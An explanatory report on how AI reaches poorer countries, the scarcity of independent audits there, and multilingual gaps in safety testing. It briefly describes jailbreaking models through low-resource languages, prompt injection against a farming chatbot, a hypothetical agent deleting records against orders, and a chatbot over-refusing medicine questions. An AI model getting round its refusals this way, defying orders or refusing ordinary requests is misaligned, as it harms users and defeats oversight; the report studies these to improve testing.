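# Uneven global AI deployment and where alignment failures will first surface

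## What does the question mean, and how does AI reach these settings?

A fairly small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the AI systems that people use around the world. Lenders, ministries, clinics and phone owners use these systems in countries and languages that the builders may know little about. Researchers of uneven deployment study whether AI systems get less testing and oversight in poorer countries, whether they go wrong more often there, and where people will first notice the failures.

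*Causal credit scoring is here and is the future*, an opinion column in The Standard by the head of a debt-recovery firm, illustrates phone lending with a vegetable seller in Kenya who needs 5,000 shillings (a little under 40 US dollars) to restock her stall. She taps her phone, and 90 seconds later the money is in her M-Pesa account, a mobile wallet. She needs no payslip or guarantor because the lender's software has scored her on about a hundred signals of how she handles money. This kind of loan is ordinary, but the column gives no source for its figures, including the claim that some eight million Kenyans, one in six, now rely on their phones for credit.

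### What counts as a failure, and when it surfaces

Suppose the app turns the seller down for a bad reason. The firm that built the scoring model may never have checked it on market traders. She cannot see her score, may not know where to complain, and will probably borrow from someone else. If systems get less testing in places like hers, if safeguards against harmful output work less well there, and if people have fewer ways to complain, then failures should appear there earlier and do more damage before anyone stops them. Some critics go further and call these populations de facto testbeds, meaning that they are exposed to a system before anyone knows how well it works for them, without the consent, monitoring and redress of a proper trial.

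Each of those premises is an empirical claim and could turn out false. Even if they all hold, the reasoning has a gap, because where failures surface depends on who is looking as well as on how much goes wrong. A place with few complaint channels will produce few complaints, so the people who suffer a failure first may be the last to make it known. A failure *occurs* when the system does the wrong thing, and it *surfaces* when someone able to act on it recognises and reports it, perhaps years later and in another country. A lender's model might penalise irregular income in Nairobi from its first day in use, and the fault might surface only when a researcher in London tests a similar product on British gig workers.

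"Alignment failure" covers any case where an AI system pursues or produces something other than what its developers, its users or the people it affects intended. In the narrow sense, a model acts against its instructions. For example, a firm tells a software agent to leave the customer records alone, and the agent deletes some of them because that is the quickest way to finish its task. In the broad sense, a system does exactly what its builders set it to do, but they set it to do the wrong thing. They could not measure the outcome they wanted, so they trained the system on a measurable substitute, or proxy target.

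The Kenyan column shows how a substitute can go wrong. Lenders notice that people who top up their airtime regularly tend to repay. That regularity may come from discipline, or it may come from a salaried job, in which case both the top-ups and the repayments stop when the job ends. Repayment is itself a substitute. A model could predict it very well while lending to people who repay by going without food, and the lender would consider those loans successful even though the borrowers would not.

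(The broad sense also takes in some things that many AI safety researchers would call plain incompetence, such as a chatbot that gives a wrong dose because it has a weak grasp of Hausa. The developer did not intend that answer either, so it counts here, but it is a different kind of problem from an agent that ignores an order.)

Where trouble first appears may well depend on which of the two senses is meant. A model can do much harm by defying instructions only if somebody has given it tools, permissions and a long task, and the firms that do this most are probably software companies in rich countries and the AI developers themselves. A bad proxy target can do much harm even in a simple scoring formula, if the formula decides something that matters to a lot of people.

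### How developers train a model and its refusals

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it gets good at predicting what comes next. In the process it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. At this stage it will continue a recipe for poison as readily as a recipe for bread.

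Further rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first show it example conversations with good answers. Then people, or another model standing in for them, compare several answers to the same question, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Developers train refusals in the same way, by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals and rewarding the model for declining. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics to look up, so a harmful request in an unfamiliar form or language can succeed even if the model reliably refuses similar requests in familiar ones.

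Many services therefore add a separate filter. This second program, often a smaller model, checks the user's request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Filters also learn from examples, so one trained on few threats or suicide notes in Amharic has little basis for recognizing new ones.

This dependence on examples makes the supply of text important. A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples to train on, even if many people speak it. Yoruba and Javanese are both low-resource, though each has tens of millions of speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages of poorer countries remain scarce online despite having hundreds of millions of speakers.

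The gap with English has narrowed for some languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) tracks Japanese scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese in 2023, 20 points behind its English score, and GPT-4o scored 80% in 2024, 9 points behind. Japanese has a huge amount of text online, though, and MMLU doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

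Three terms for checking a system also need definitions, because people often use them interchangeably. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a system does, before or after release, such as MMLU. It need not be an exam. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025), for example, sets out a framework that starts from rights such as health, security and non-discrimination. An *audit* is a narrower exercise in which someone independent examines one particular system, in use or nearly so, and documents what they find. For the phone lender, an outsider would obtain its decisions and work out which traders it refuses and why. *Deployment monitoring* means watching the system in real use to find failures. A model can pass hundreds of evaluations and still be used in a country where nobody has audited the product built on it or monitors how it performs.

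### How the systems arrive

The most visible route is the general chatbot, which anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use. Its developer trains the model, runs the filters and holds the conversation logs, so it could see failures wherever the chatbot is used if someone there checks the logs and can read the language.

Many people use AI by writing to an assistant inside WhatsApp, or to a number that a clinic or a farming charity runs, and never open a chatbot's own app. A language model from one of the big developers writes the reply, but the organisation in the middle adds its own instructions and documents. This makes responsibility unclear, because a wrong answer about a fertiliser may come from the model, the charity's instructions or an outdated leaflet, and the farmer cannot tell which.

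Scoring systems differ in that the people they affect do not choose them and may not know they exist. A lender buys or builds one to decide who gets credit, and a government agency may buy one to rank benefit applicants or flag children at risk. These systems matter most in the informal economy, meaning work and trade without registered contracts, payslips or social insurance. A vegetable seller has no payslip for a bank to check, as a salaried clerk does, so her lender relies on whatever data her phone use generates.

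Finally, local firms, universities and ministries adapt models themselves. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further on, say, Swahili medical notes. The World Bank encourages a similar approach, which it calls "small AI". Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices, and its *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing economies to adapt such tools to local languages and needs and to leave building frontier models to others. Local adaptation can fix the language problem that a distant developer neglects, but it also leaves the adapter responsible for safety. The download does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers, further training can weaken the model's refusals, and the developer sees none of the conversations.

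### How many people use them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported more than a billion users in August 2026 in *From asking to doing* (2026). Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which gives figures for June, reports that over half of active users now write mostly in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The languages whose share has grown fastest since July 2023 are Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reported, from a column by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that India had 100 million weekly users when the worldwide total was about 800 million.

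Microsoft's series is the best for comparisons across products. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period, using anonymised data that Microsoft's software sends back, corrected for device market share, internet access and population. The corrections presumably matter more in countries where most people own only a cheap phone. Microsoft divides the world into Global North and Global South, a rough shorthand in which the South usually means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft's next report, as covered by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

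| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft says the divide is widening and OpenAI says it is closing, mostly because they measure it differently. Microsoft counts percentage points, and by that measure the gap has grown in every period. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed most in the second quarter of 2026. It also finds that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a composite of income, schooling and life expectancy. Countries that start from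 very little can grow fast in relative terms and still fall further behind in percentage points. The last column of the table suggests less change than either company describes, since use in the North has stayed at about 1.75 times use in the South for more than a year.

These percentages also don't show how many of the world's AI users live in the South. The world average implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South as Microsoft defines it, which makes roughly two in three AI users Southern. The South's share of the population can only be that large if it includes China. Without China, its share of AI users would fall, probably to around half.

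Much of the gap in AI use between the regions comes from internet access. Microsoft puts internet use at 90.1% of the population in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing each region's rate of generative AI use by its rate of internet use gives roughly 31% of people online in the North and 23% in the South. This gap is a good deal smaller than the gap across whole populations.

When countries are grouped by income, the sharper drop in use is between middle-income and low-income countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use by the Bank's 2026 figures, though they hold somewhere under a tenth of the world's people. So evidence about chatbots in "poorer countries" nearly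 always comes from places like India, Brazil, Kenya or Nigeria, which the Bank classes as middle-income, and covers very little about low-income countries such as Chad or Burundi.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finds that use of its own product rises more steeply with income. In a 2025 edition of its usage index, Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that a 1% rise in income per person goes with a 0.7% rise in Claude use per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and argues that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. If that is right, income is a poor guide to exposure in the group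 of countries where most of the new users are.

All of these figures count people who choose to use AI, so the vegetable seller's loan would not add her to the count. Nobody publishes a comparable count of people scored by AI systems, so the adoption statistics probably understate contact with AI most where lenders and governments rely on such systems.

### What people use them for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the most detailed study of chatbot use in these countries. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and sorted the 202,590 conversations by purpose and topic. Personal matters made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and work and coursework each made up about a fifth. (Anthropic (2026) finds that coursework's share of Claude use is highest in countries where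 income per person is lowest.) The largest single topic was health and wellness in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. In Nigeria, current affairs was the second-largest topic.

In some conversations, the answer could matter a great deal to the user. One user lists symptoms and asks what a newly prescribed medicine does. A Nigerian user asks what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who has stopped replying. The share of conversations in which people mainly disclose feelings or personal circumstances grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more. These conversations were less often in English. In India, 69% were, compared with 89% of conversations that give the model a task. Most of that difference comes from the topics, and the language-detection software has trouble with Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters. Even so, a test in English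 would miss a fair part of what these users confide.

The sample is skewed. The participants came from Clickworker, a website for paid online piecework, two-thirds of them were men, and anyone who reaches AI only through WhatsApp is missing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also did not check whether the answers were correct. They can show that people in countries with far fewer doctors per head than rich ones turn to ChatGPT first with health questions, but not whether it serves them well.

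*Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026), a study from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, draws on interviews with 56 experts and practitioners in law, education and journalism across 24 countries. Its main finding is that, with some exceptions, practitioners in the Global South gave language models more complex and valuable work, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were typically more cautious. Popken and Raman's explanation is that the models have begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists where these are in short supply. Interviewees in the South were also more positive about the technology, though they complained of patchy connections, devices and training. In some regions of Mexico, a whole school may share one computer.

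If this pattern is general, it greatly affects where failures do harm. A lawyer reviewing a draft can fix a mistake in a few minutes, but someone without a lawyer who receives advice containing the same mistake may lose their case.

It is unclear whether this pattern is general. The study interviewed 56 people in 24 countries, an average of between two and three per country, spread over three professions, so a contrast between North and South can rest on a few people. The project also began in 2023, so some of the practices may belong to older models. The published examples fit the headline claim only loosely. The chatbot that guides people through small claims tribunals is in Singapore, the AI tutor with thousands of students is in the United Arab Emirates, and the lawyers who use models to translate interviews are in Qatar. These are three of the richest countries in the world, and the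 first two lead Microsoft's adoption table. The South African journalists use AI for match reports and rewritten press releases, which are some of the lowest-stakes work in journalism. Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and why people took it up, but not how common it is. Establishing that stretched institutions lead to riskier use would take a survey with a proper sample.

Popken and Raman also interviewed companies that develop language models. Firms that assessed human rights risks at all mostly did so late, when they were building a finished model into a product. Some had looked at outputs in countries outside the United States, but none said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. This is telling because company representatives had good reason to mention such work if they had done it.

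## Do AI systems in poorer countries get less independent testing?

Outsiders could do the testing that developers leave undone. For *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for audits and assessments of AI systems in use across the Global South, excluding China, and found fewer than twenty published in ten years, in regions that hold most of the world's people. For contrast, they cite 234 algorithms documented in Latin America's public sector alone, and 524 firms that supply AI assurance (auditing, testing and related services) in the United Kingdom.

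These figures count reports, algorithms and firms, so dividing one by another doesn't give an audit rate. The first figure is also less reliable than it appears.

### What went into the count

Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit strictly, as an independent examination of one system. They exclude journalism, policy maps, rankings of how ready countries are for AI, and checks that developers run on their own systems. They include second-party audits, in which the auditor works under contract and gets access from whoever runs or pays for the system, and third-party audits, in which outsiders work with what they can get. The paper describes eight cases that come close to this definition.

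| System | Who examined it | What they had to work with | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child-welfare risk scores, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | Government data, under a confidentiality agreement | No |
| Matching of job seekers to vacancies, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | Records of more than 25,000 job seekers | No |
| Robot Laura, hospital alerts, Brazil | Eticas | 2,874 patient records from one hospital | Yes |
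| Teenage pregnancy predictions, Salta, Argentina | University of Buenos Aires | The system's published methodology | Yes |
| Face recognition for finding fugitives, Buenos Aires | Technical examiners | Access under a court order | Through the court case |
| Commercial face and speech recognition on Indian users (three studies) | Academic researchers | Queries to the services from outside | Yes |

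Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The South Asian audits all come from India, and they test commercial services that any programmer can call over the internet rather than a system that an Indian agency had deployed.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the strict total at ten to fifteen but don't list the cases that would take it past eight. Their looser total of under twenty depends on how they count some larger bodies of work. GobLab, a public innovation lab at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has published short summaries of its bias and transparency checks on more than a dozen public-sector models. (It began this work in 2020, and its director sought funding from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation lab, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*.) Eticas has made thirteen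 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Counting each GobLab model separately would bring the published total to around twenty, and adding Eticas's thirteen would take it past thirty. The count stays below twenty only if a whole portfolio counts as one item. Either way, the total is at most a few dozen examinations for several billion people.

The count of 234 algorithms is also unreliable. Researchers compiling the inventories often could not find out who operated an algorithm, how it worked or whether it was still running. Some of the 234 may be defunct, and the inventories probably miss many others.

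Eticas has a financial interest in a low count. Its commercial arm sells audits, its staff did three of the eight cases above, and the paper argues that development funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their money, which would bring more work to firms like Eticas. But the count is easy to refute if it is too low, since anyone who knows of a missing audit can point to it.

Chile's transparency council, a public body with nothing to sell, has had trouble getting full information about the state's automated systems. In September 2025 it sent requests, which included questions about audits, to 18 agencies that seemed likely to use such systems in benefits or public services. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reports that ten agencies said they had them. Five of the 18, including the public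 health insurer and the electoral service, did not provide everything the council asked for. Six of the ten with systems had no dedicated section on their websites explaining them. This is evidence about openness more than about testing, but an outsider who can't learn what a system does has little chance of auditing it.

### A child-welfare model and its proxy target

The paper's most detailed case is an audit that Eticas finished in March 2020 and that the institutions behind it never released. A government in the Southern Cone, the southern end of South America, had a model that scored children for risk across a dataset of 3.9 million. It was meant to find children whose rights were in danger so that local childhood offices could support them. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, so the auditors had unusually broad access to the data. Galdon Clavell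 and Magaard now report the findings without naming the country or the institution.

The model uses 280 variables about a child and the child's parents, siblings, household and surroundings. They come from seven official sources, including the census, education records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Every month the model generates priority lists for offices in pilot municipalities, with a suggested alert for any child in the top 5% of estimated risk.

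No database records whether someone is violating a child's rights, so the model had to predict a proxy. Entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family was chosen from five candidates. According to the auditors, it was chosen because the model could predict it best, not because it was the closest to a violation of rights.

Separation would be predictable because it is an official decision, and the officials who make it probably rely on much the same records that feed the model. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, because it has no free place, a judge decides otherwise, or nobody reports the case. The training data labels all of these children as low risk. The model therefore learns to pick out children who resemble the agency's past cases, and a child whom the state has always overlooked will tend to get a low score. This is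 an alignment failure in the broad sense, and caseworkers received the score labelled as "risk of vulnerability".

The developers' headline measure was an area under the curve of 0.94. This means that, for a random pair of children, one later separated from the family and one not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But caseworkers receive a list of alerts, not pairs of children to compare, and at the alert threshold the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated.

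Separations occur in about 3 of every 1,000 children. Among 100,000 children, that means about 300 cases to find using 5,000 alerts.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The model catches 219 of the 300 and misses 81. About 4% of its alerts are right (219 out of 5,000).

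Because separations are rare, a smaller share of the alerts are correct. If separations were ten times as common and the model's error rates stayed the same, about a third of the alerts would be right. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that rarity inflates the 0.94, but strictly speaking it doesn't, because the measure always compares one child who was separated with one who wasn't, regardless of how many there are of each.

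How bad 4% is depends on what happens after an alert. An office that picked 5,000 children at random would find 15 of the 300, so the model is much better than chance at predicting its own target. If an alert leads to a visit and an offer of help, many wrong alerts may be tolerable, and some will reach children who do need help, since "wrong" only means that no separation followed. If it leads to an investigation, thousands of families come under suspicion needlessly. The auditors worry more about the 81 children who were separated without an alert, more than one in four of all those separated. A caseworker who takes 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" may overlook a child who has no alert.

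The auditors also found that children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Scores rose as parents' schooling and the municipality's income fell, which is why Eticas describes the model as a detector of poverty. Children with national citizenship were rated high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identity number and so barely appear in the records, so this difference probably doesn't mean that they are safer. Indigenous children got higher scores than others, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out doesn't help much when other variables, such as income or place, carry the same information, and it makes the difference harder to monitor.

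These comparisons show who gets high scores, but not whose scores are wrong. Poor children may well enter separation programmes more often. If so, the model predicts its target correctly, and any injustice lies in the agency's decisions. Comparing error rates between groups would help to distinguish model error from unfair agency decisions, and the auditors recommended that kind of analysis.

One more defect needs no statistics. The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without parental information, from both training and testing. The live system scored them all the same, every month. A model will return a number for any row of data, including rows unlike anything it has seen, and nothing in the number warns the caseworker. (This finding sits awkwardly with another one. The auditors ran their comparison on the developers' test data and give a figure for ages 14 to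 17, though 16- and 17-year-olds were supposedly missing from it. Only the full report could settle that.)

Eticas recommended telling every user what the model really predicts, giving the detection rate first, and recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation. It does not know whether anyone acted on these recommendations, and assumes the system is still running.

### Robot Laura and the problem of small numbers

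Eticas's audit of Robot Laura is the only one of its audits in this group that outsiders can check. Robot Laura warns hospital staff in Brazil that a patient may be deteriorating. It uses the last five sets of vital signs over 24 hours, along with age, sex, ward and length of stay, to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million visits in 40 clinics and hospitals. Its makers joined the audit voluntarily, according to a blog post by the Inter-American Development Bank, which organised the audit. Companies that expect an embarrassing result can decline to take part, so voluntary audits may well make the field look better than it is.

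The full report, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), covers 2,874 records. The system deliberately predicts about twice as many deaths as occur, because a false alarm takes some of a nurse's time, while a missed case may lead to a death. It missed 23 of 421 deaths among adults. About half of its alerts were right overall, but among patients aged 18 to 39, the share that were right (the positive predictive value) was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call findings like this one striking and repeat the recommendation that hospitals warn staff that the system underestimates risk for younger women.

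The raw counts don't support that warning very well.

| Patients aged 18–39 | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 | 12 |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Alerts followed by death | 19 (67.9%) | 11 (39.3%) |
| Deaths without an alert | 1 | 1 |

The gap between 67.9% and 39.3% is a difference of eight patients. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). This was also one of many comparisons in the audit.

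The direction is also wrong. If a smaller share of the alerts for women come true, a larger share are false alarms, so the system overestimates women's risk. Younger women died less often than younger men (5.5% against 14%), and a system that detects deaths equally well in both groups will always produce a larger share of false alarms in the group with the lower death rate. Underestimated risk would appear as a larger share of deaths without an alert. That share was 8.3% for younger women and 5.0% for younger men, but the system missed only one death in each group. The evidence is slightly stronger but still weak for ages 40 to 59, where the system missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men.

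Death is a proxy target here too. If a nurse answers an alert in time and the patient lives, the alert counts as a false alarm, so some of the system's apparent mistakes may be successes. The records also came from one hospital, and each hospital's medical team sets its own thresholds. The audit does show that an outside team can get patient-level data, test for differences and publish the counts so that others can correct the conclusions, but nobody can do the same for the child-welfare model.

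### Audits without cooperation

The other cases show what outsiders can learn without the operator's invitation. The government of Salta, a province of Argentina, used a model to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. *AI and Inclusion*, a study by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, names Microsoft as the developer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the method from what its makers had published and found bias in the database and contamination in the training data. Contamination usually means that the same or nearly the same records appear in both the training and test data. A model can then score well by remembering cases, and its accuracy on new people remains unknown.

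In Buenos Aires, it took a lawsuit to uncover misuse of the city's face recognition system. Two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system, which the law allowed the city to use only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Technical examiners working under a court order found evidence in the logs that someone had used it to run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. A benchmark of face-matching accuracy could not have revealed this misuse, because the software may have matched every face correctly.

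Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software used in the Indian state of Telangana to decide whether records in different government databases belong to the same person. An error can make someone lose their welfare benefits, for example if the system merges a poor applicant's records with those of a car owner who has the same name. Amnesty could not get access to the system, and in 2024 it published its method and human rights findings instead of an audit. A local charity with less money and a less well-known name would probably not get access either.

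Some outsiders who lack access to a system study its outcomes instead. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the national rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections, broken down by caste. This method only works where someone records the outcomes and lets outsiders see them.

Where project teams do cooperate, assessors can work quickly and early. Eticas's thirteen assessments, carried out with the German development agency GIZ, covered systems such as crop disease detection in Ghana, landslide warnings in Rwanda and a farming advice service in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The farming team had worked hard on accuracy, checking answers against prepared question sets and having people review sensitive topics. But it had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a message or document,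 and no plan for handling an AI-specific incident. Teams that fixed such problems received no certification or funding for doing so. All thirteen assessments found problems that Eticas itself judged worth acting on.

### Do richer countries test more?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no count of published audits in North America or Europe under the same rules, so their total can't show how wide the gap is. The number of British firms (524) can't replace that count, because only 84 of them specialise in AI assurance and a firm can do a lot of work without publishing any audits.

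Rich countries don't seem to publish many audits of this kind either. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to get an annual bias audit, yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one. The same may be true of child-welfare scoring. Derechos Digitales studied Chile's Child Alert System, which GobLab's university built with a New Zealand university. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the country of the system they audited, so it may not be this one.) The Chilean system's lead developer had earlier produced a well-known screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Her team reviewed seven such tools, six of them from the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Denmark, and found little public documentation of their ethics. Almost none had been analyzed against an ethical framework.

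A better comparison exists for online platforms. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of search engines, social media, shops and other services open to the public, published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 100 covered the United States, 24 Germany, 10 the United Kingdom, 5 Brazil and 4 India. Nigeria, Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt were covered by two each, and Kenya, Ethiopia, Indonesia and the Philippines by one each. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the United States had roughly a hundred times as many audits per person.

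This is stronger evidence than the Eticas count because of the platforms audited. Anyone can query Google from anywhere, and can usually make the query appear to come from another country, so lack of access can't explain the pattern. Where researchers live doesn't fully explain it either, since Swiss institutions contributed to 15 of the audits but none of the 176 focused on Switzerland. Urman and colleagues searched in English and could have missed work in other languages, but trial searches in five other European languages and Mandarin found almost nothing relevant. A quarter of the audits covered a mix of countries that can't be neatly separated. Even if all of these had included India, the United States would still be well ahead.

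(Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit this review with finding that 84% of platform audits used Western samples. That number actually belongs to an earlier study of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, which Urman and colleagues only summarise.)

The review also contradicts the claim that Sub-Saharan Africa has no published audits. For example, *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) compared YouTube's search results for COVID-19 misinformation in South Africa and the United States. The claim holds only if audits of global platforms don't count, and excluding them seems inconsistent with counting audits of commercial face recognition in India.

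The gap in independent testing between North and South is large and fairly well measured for platforms. The South has very few published audits of systems that decide on benefits, credit or child protection. It probably has fewer than the North, but nobody has measured the gap, and the review by Urman and colleagues excludes such systems by design.

### Which languages safety researchers work in

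A model that refuses harmful requests in English may not refuse them in Swahili, and researchers can find out only by testing in both.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety". The papers came from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They excluded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety and recorded which languages the rest had studied. In 2024, 118 papers dealt with English alone and 35 with any other language. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Smaller languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, alongside about thirty other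 languages, which leaves little room to examine what abuse or a threat looks like in Afrikaans. About half of the English-only papers never mention that they studied English.

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and in absolute numbers it did, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, while the field as a whole grew about twentyfold. But the share of papers that include another language stayed roughly the same, at 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. In earlier years it varied more because there were only a dozen or so papers.

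The keyword search probably misses some work, since a paper on detecting Hindi hate speech may not use the word "safety". That would make the imbalance look worse than it is. The choice of conferences has the opposite effect, because Yong and colleagues picked these as the most linguistically diverse, and the big machine learning conferences presumably publish even more English-only work.

Developers report little to fill the gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and had published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers don't routinely list the languages a model supports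 or report how it performed in each. Some developers may do more than they report. (The two papers share several authors from Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models, so they aren't fully independent.) Government AI safety institutes have begun to test models jointly in several languages, but they don't examine the clinics or ministries that use them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two countries from the South, Kenya and Singapore, among the eleven members of the institutes' network.

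*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, published between 2019 and 2026. Low-resource languages are the main focus of nine of the ten general ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers can therefore find speakers of these languages and write good questions in them, but they have done so proportionally much more often to test ability than to test safety.

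Many safety benchmarks also begin as English questions. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. Translation is cheap and makes the languages easy to compare, but a translated benchmark tests only for the harms covered in the English original. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, adds seven categories that the usual Western lists lack, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Translation can also distort the material. For one Chinese and English benchmark, ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material and altered some of the answers, so the researchers switched to another translator.

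Writing questions from scratch costs more. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than twenty institutions and outside funding. Original questions don't guarantee a balanced test either. For AraSafe, 110 native speakers from eight countries wrote the Arabic prompts, but about two-thirds of those speakers came from Egypt.

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety benchmarks averaged lowest on dialects and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence). Eighteen of the 27 test only the standard written form, which is not how most people type to a chatbot on their phone. The scores are somewhat uncertain, because when the second author rescored a sample without seeing the first scores, the two agreed exactly on 51% of them, and dialect coverage was among the qualities they agreed on least. They then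 clarified the definitions and revised the scores.

Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure how often a model or filter rejects a harmless request. Without that measure, a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines in Bengali would look safe. Only one of the 27, S-Eval, reports a trial in a live production setting.

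## Are language models less safe in languages with little training data?

In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 79% of test requests in languages with little training text, compared with fewer than 15% in languages with plenty, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026).

Results from tests in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Most of these tests measure an unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate is often higher in Swahili or Nigerian Pidgin than in English, but for some models it is lower. Sometimes a low rate only means that the model didn't understand the requests.

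### Separating the language from the model

An unsafe answer in Swahili can come about in several ways. The model may answer that kind of request in any language, it may be weak in Swahili generally, or the translation may have changed the request. A single unsafe-response rate mixes all of these together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner with a table of which pupils got which questions right can estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. The Stanford team treats models as pupils and harmful requests as questions, and counts a safe response as a correct answer. The chance of a safe response is

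P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- θ (theta), how safely the model responds in general
- δ (delta), how much safer or less safe this model is in this language
- β (beta), how hard the request is to handle safely in English
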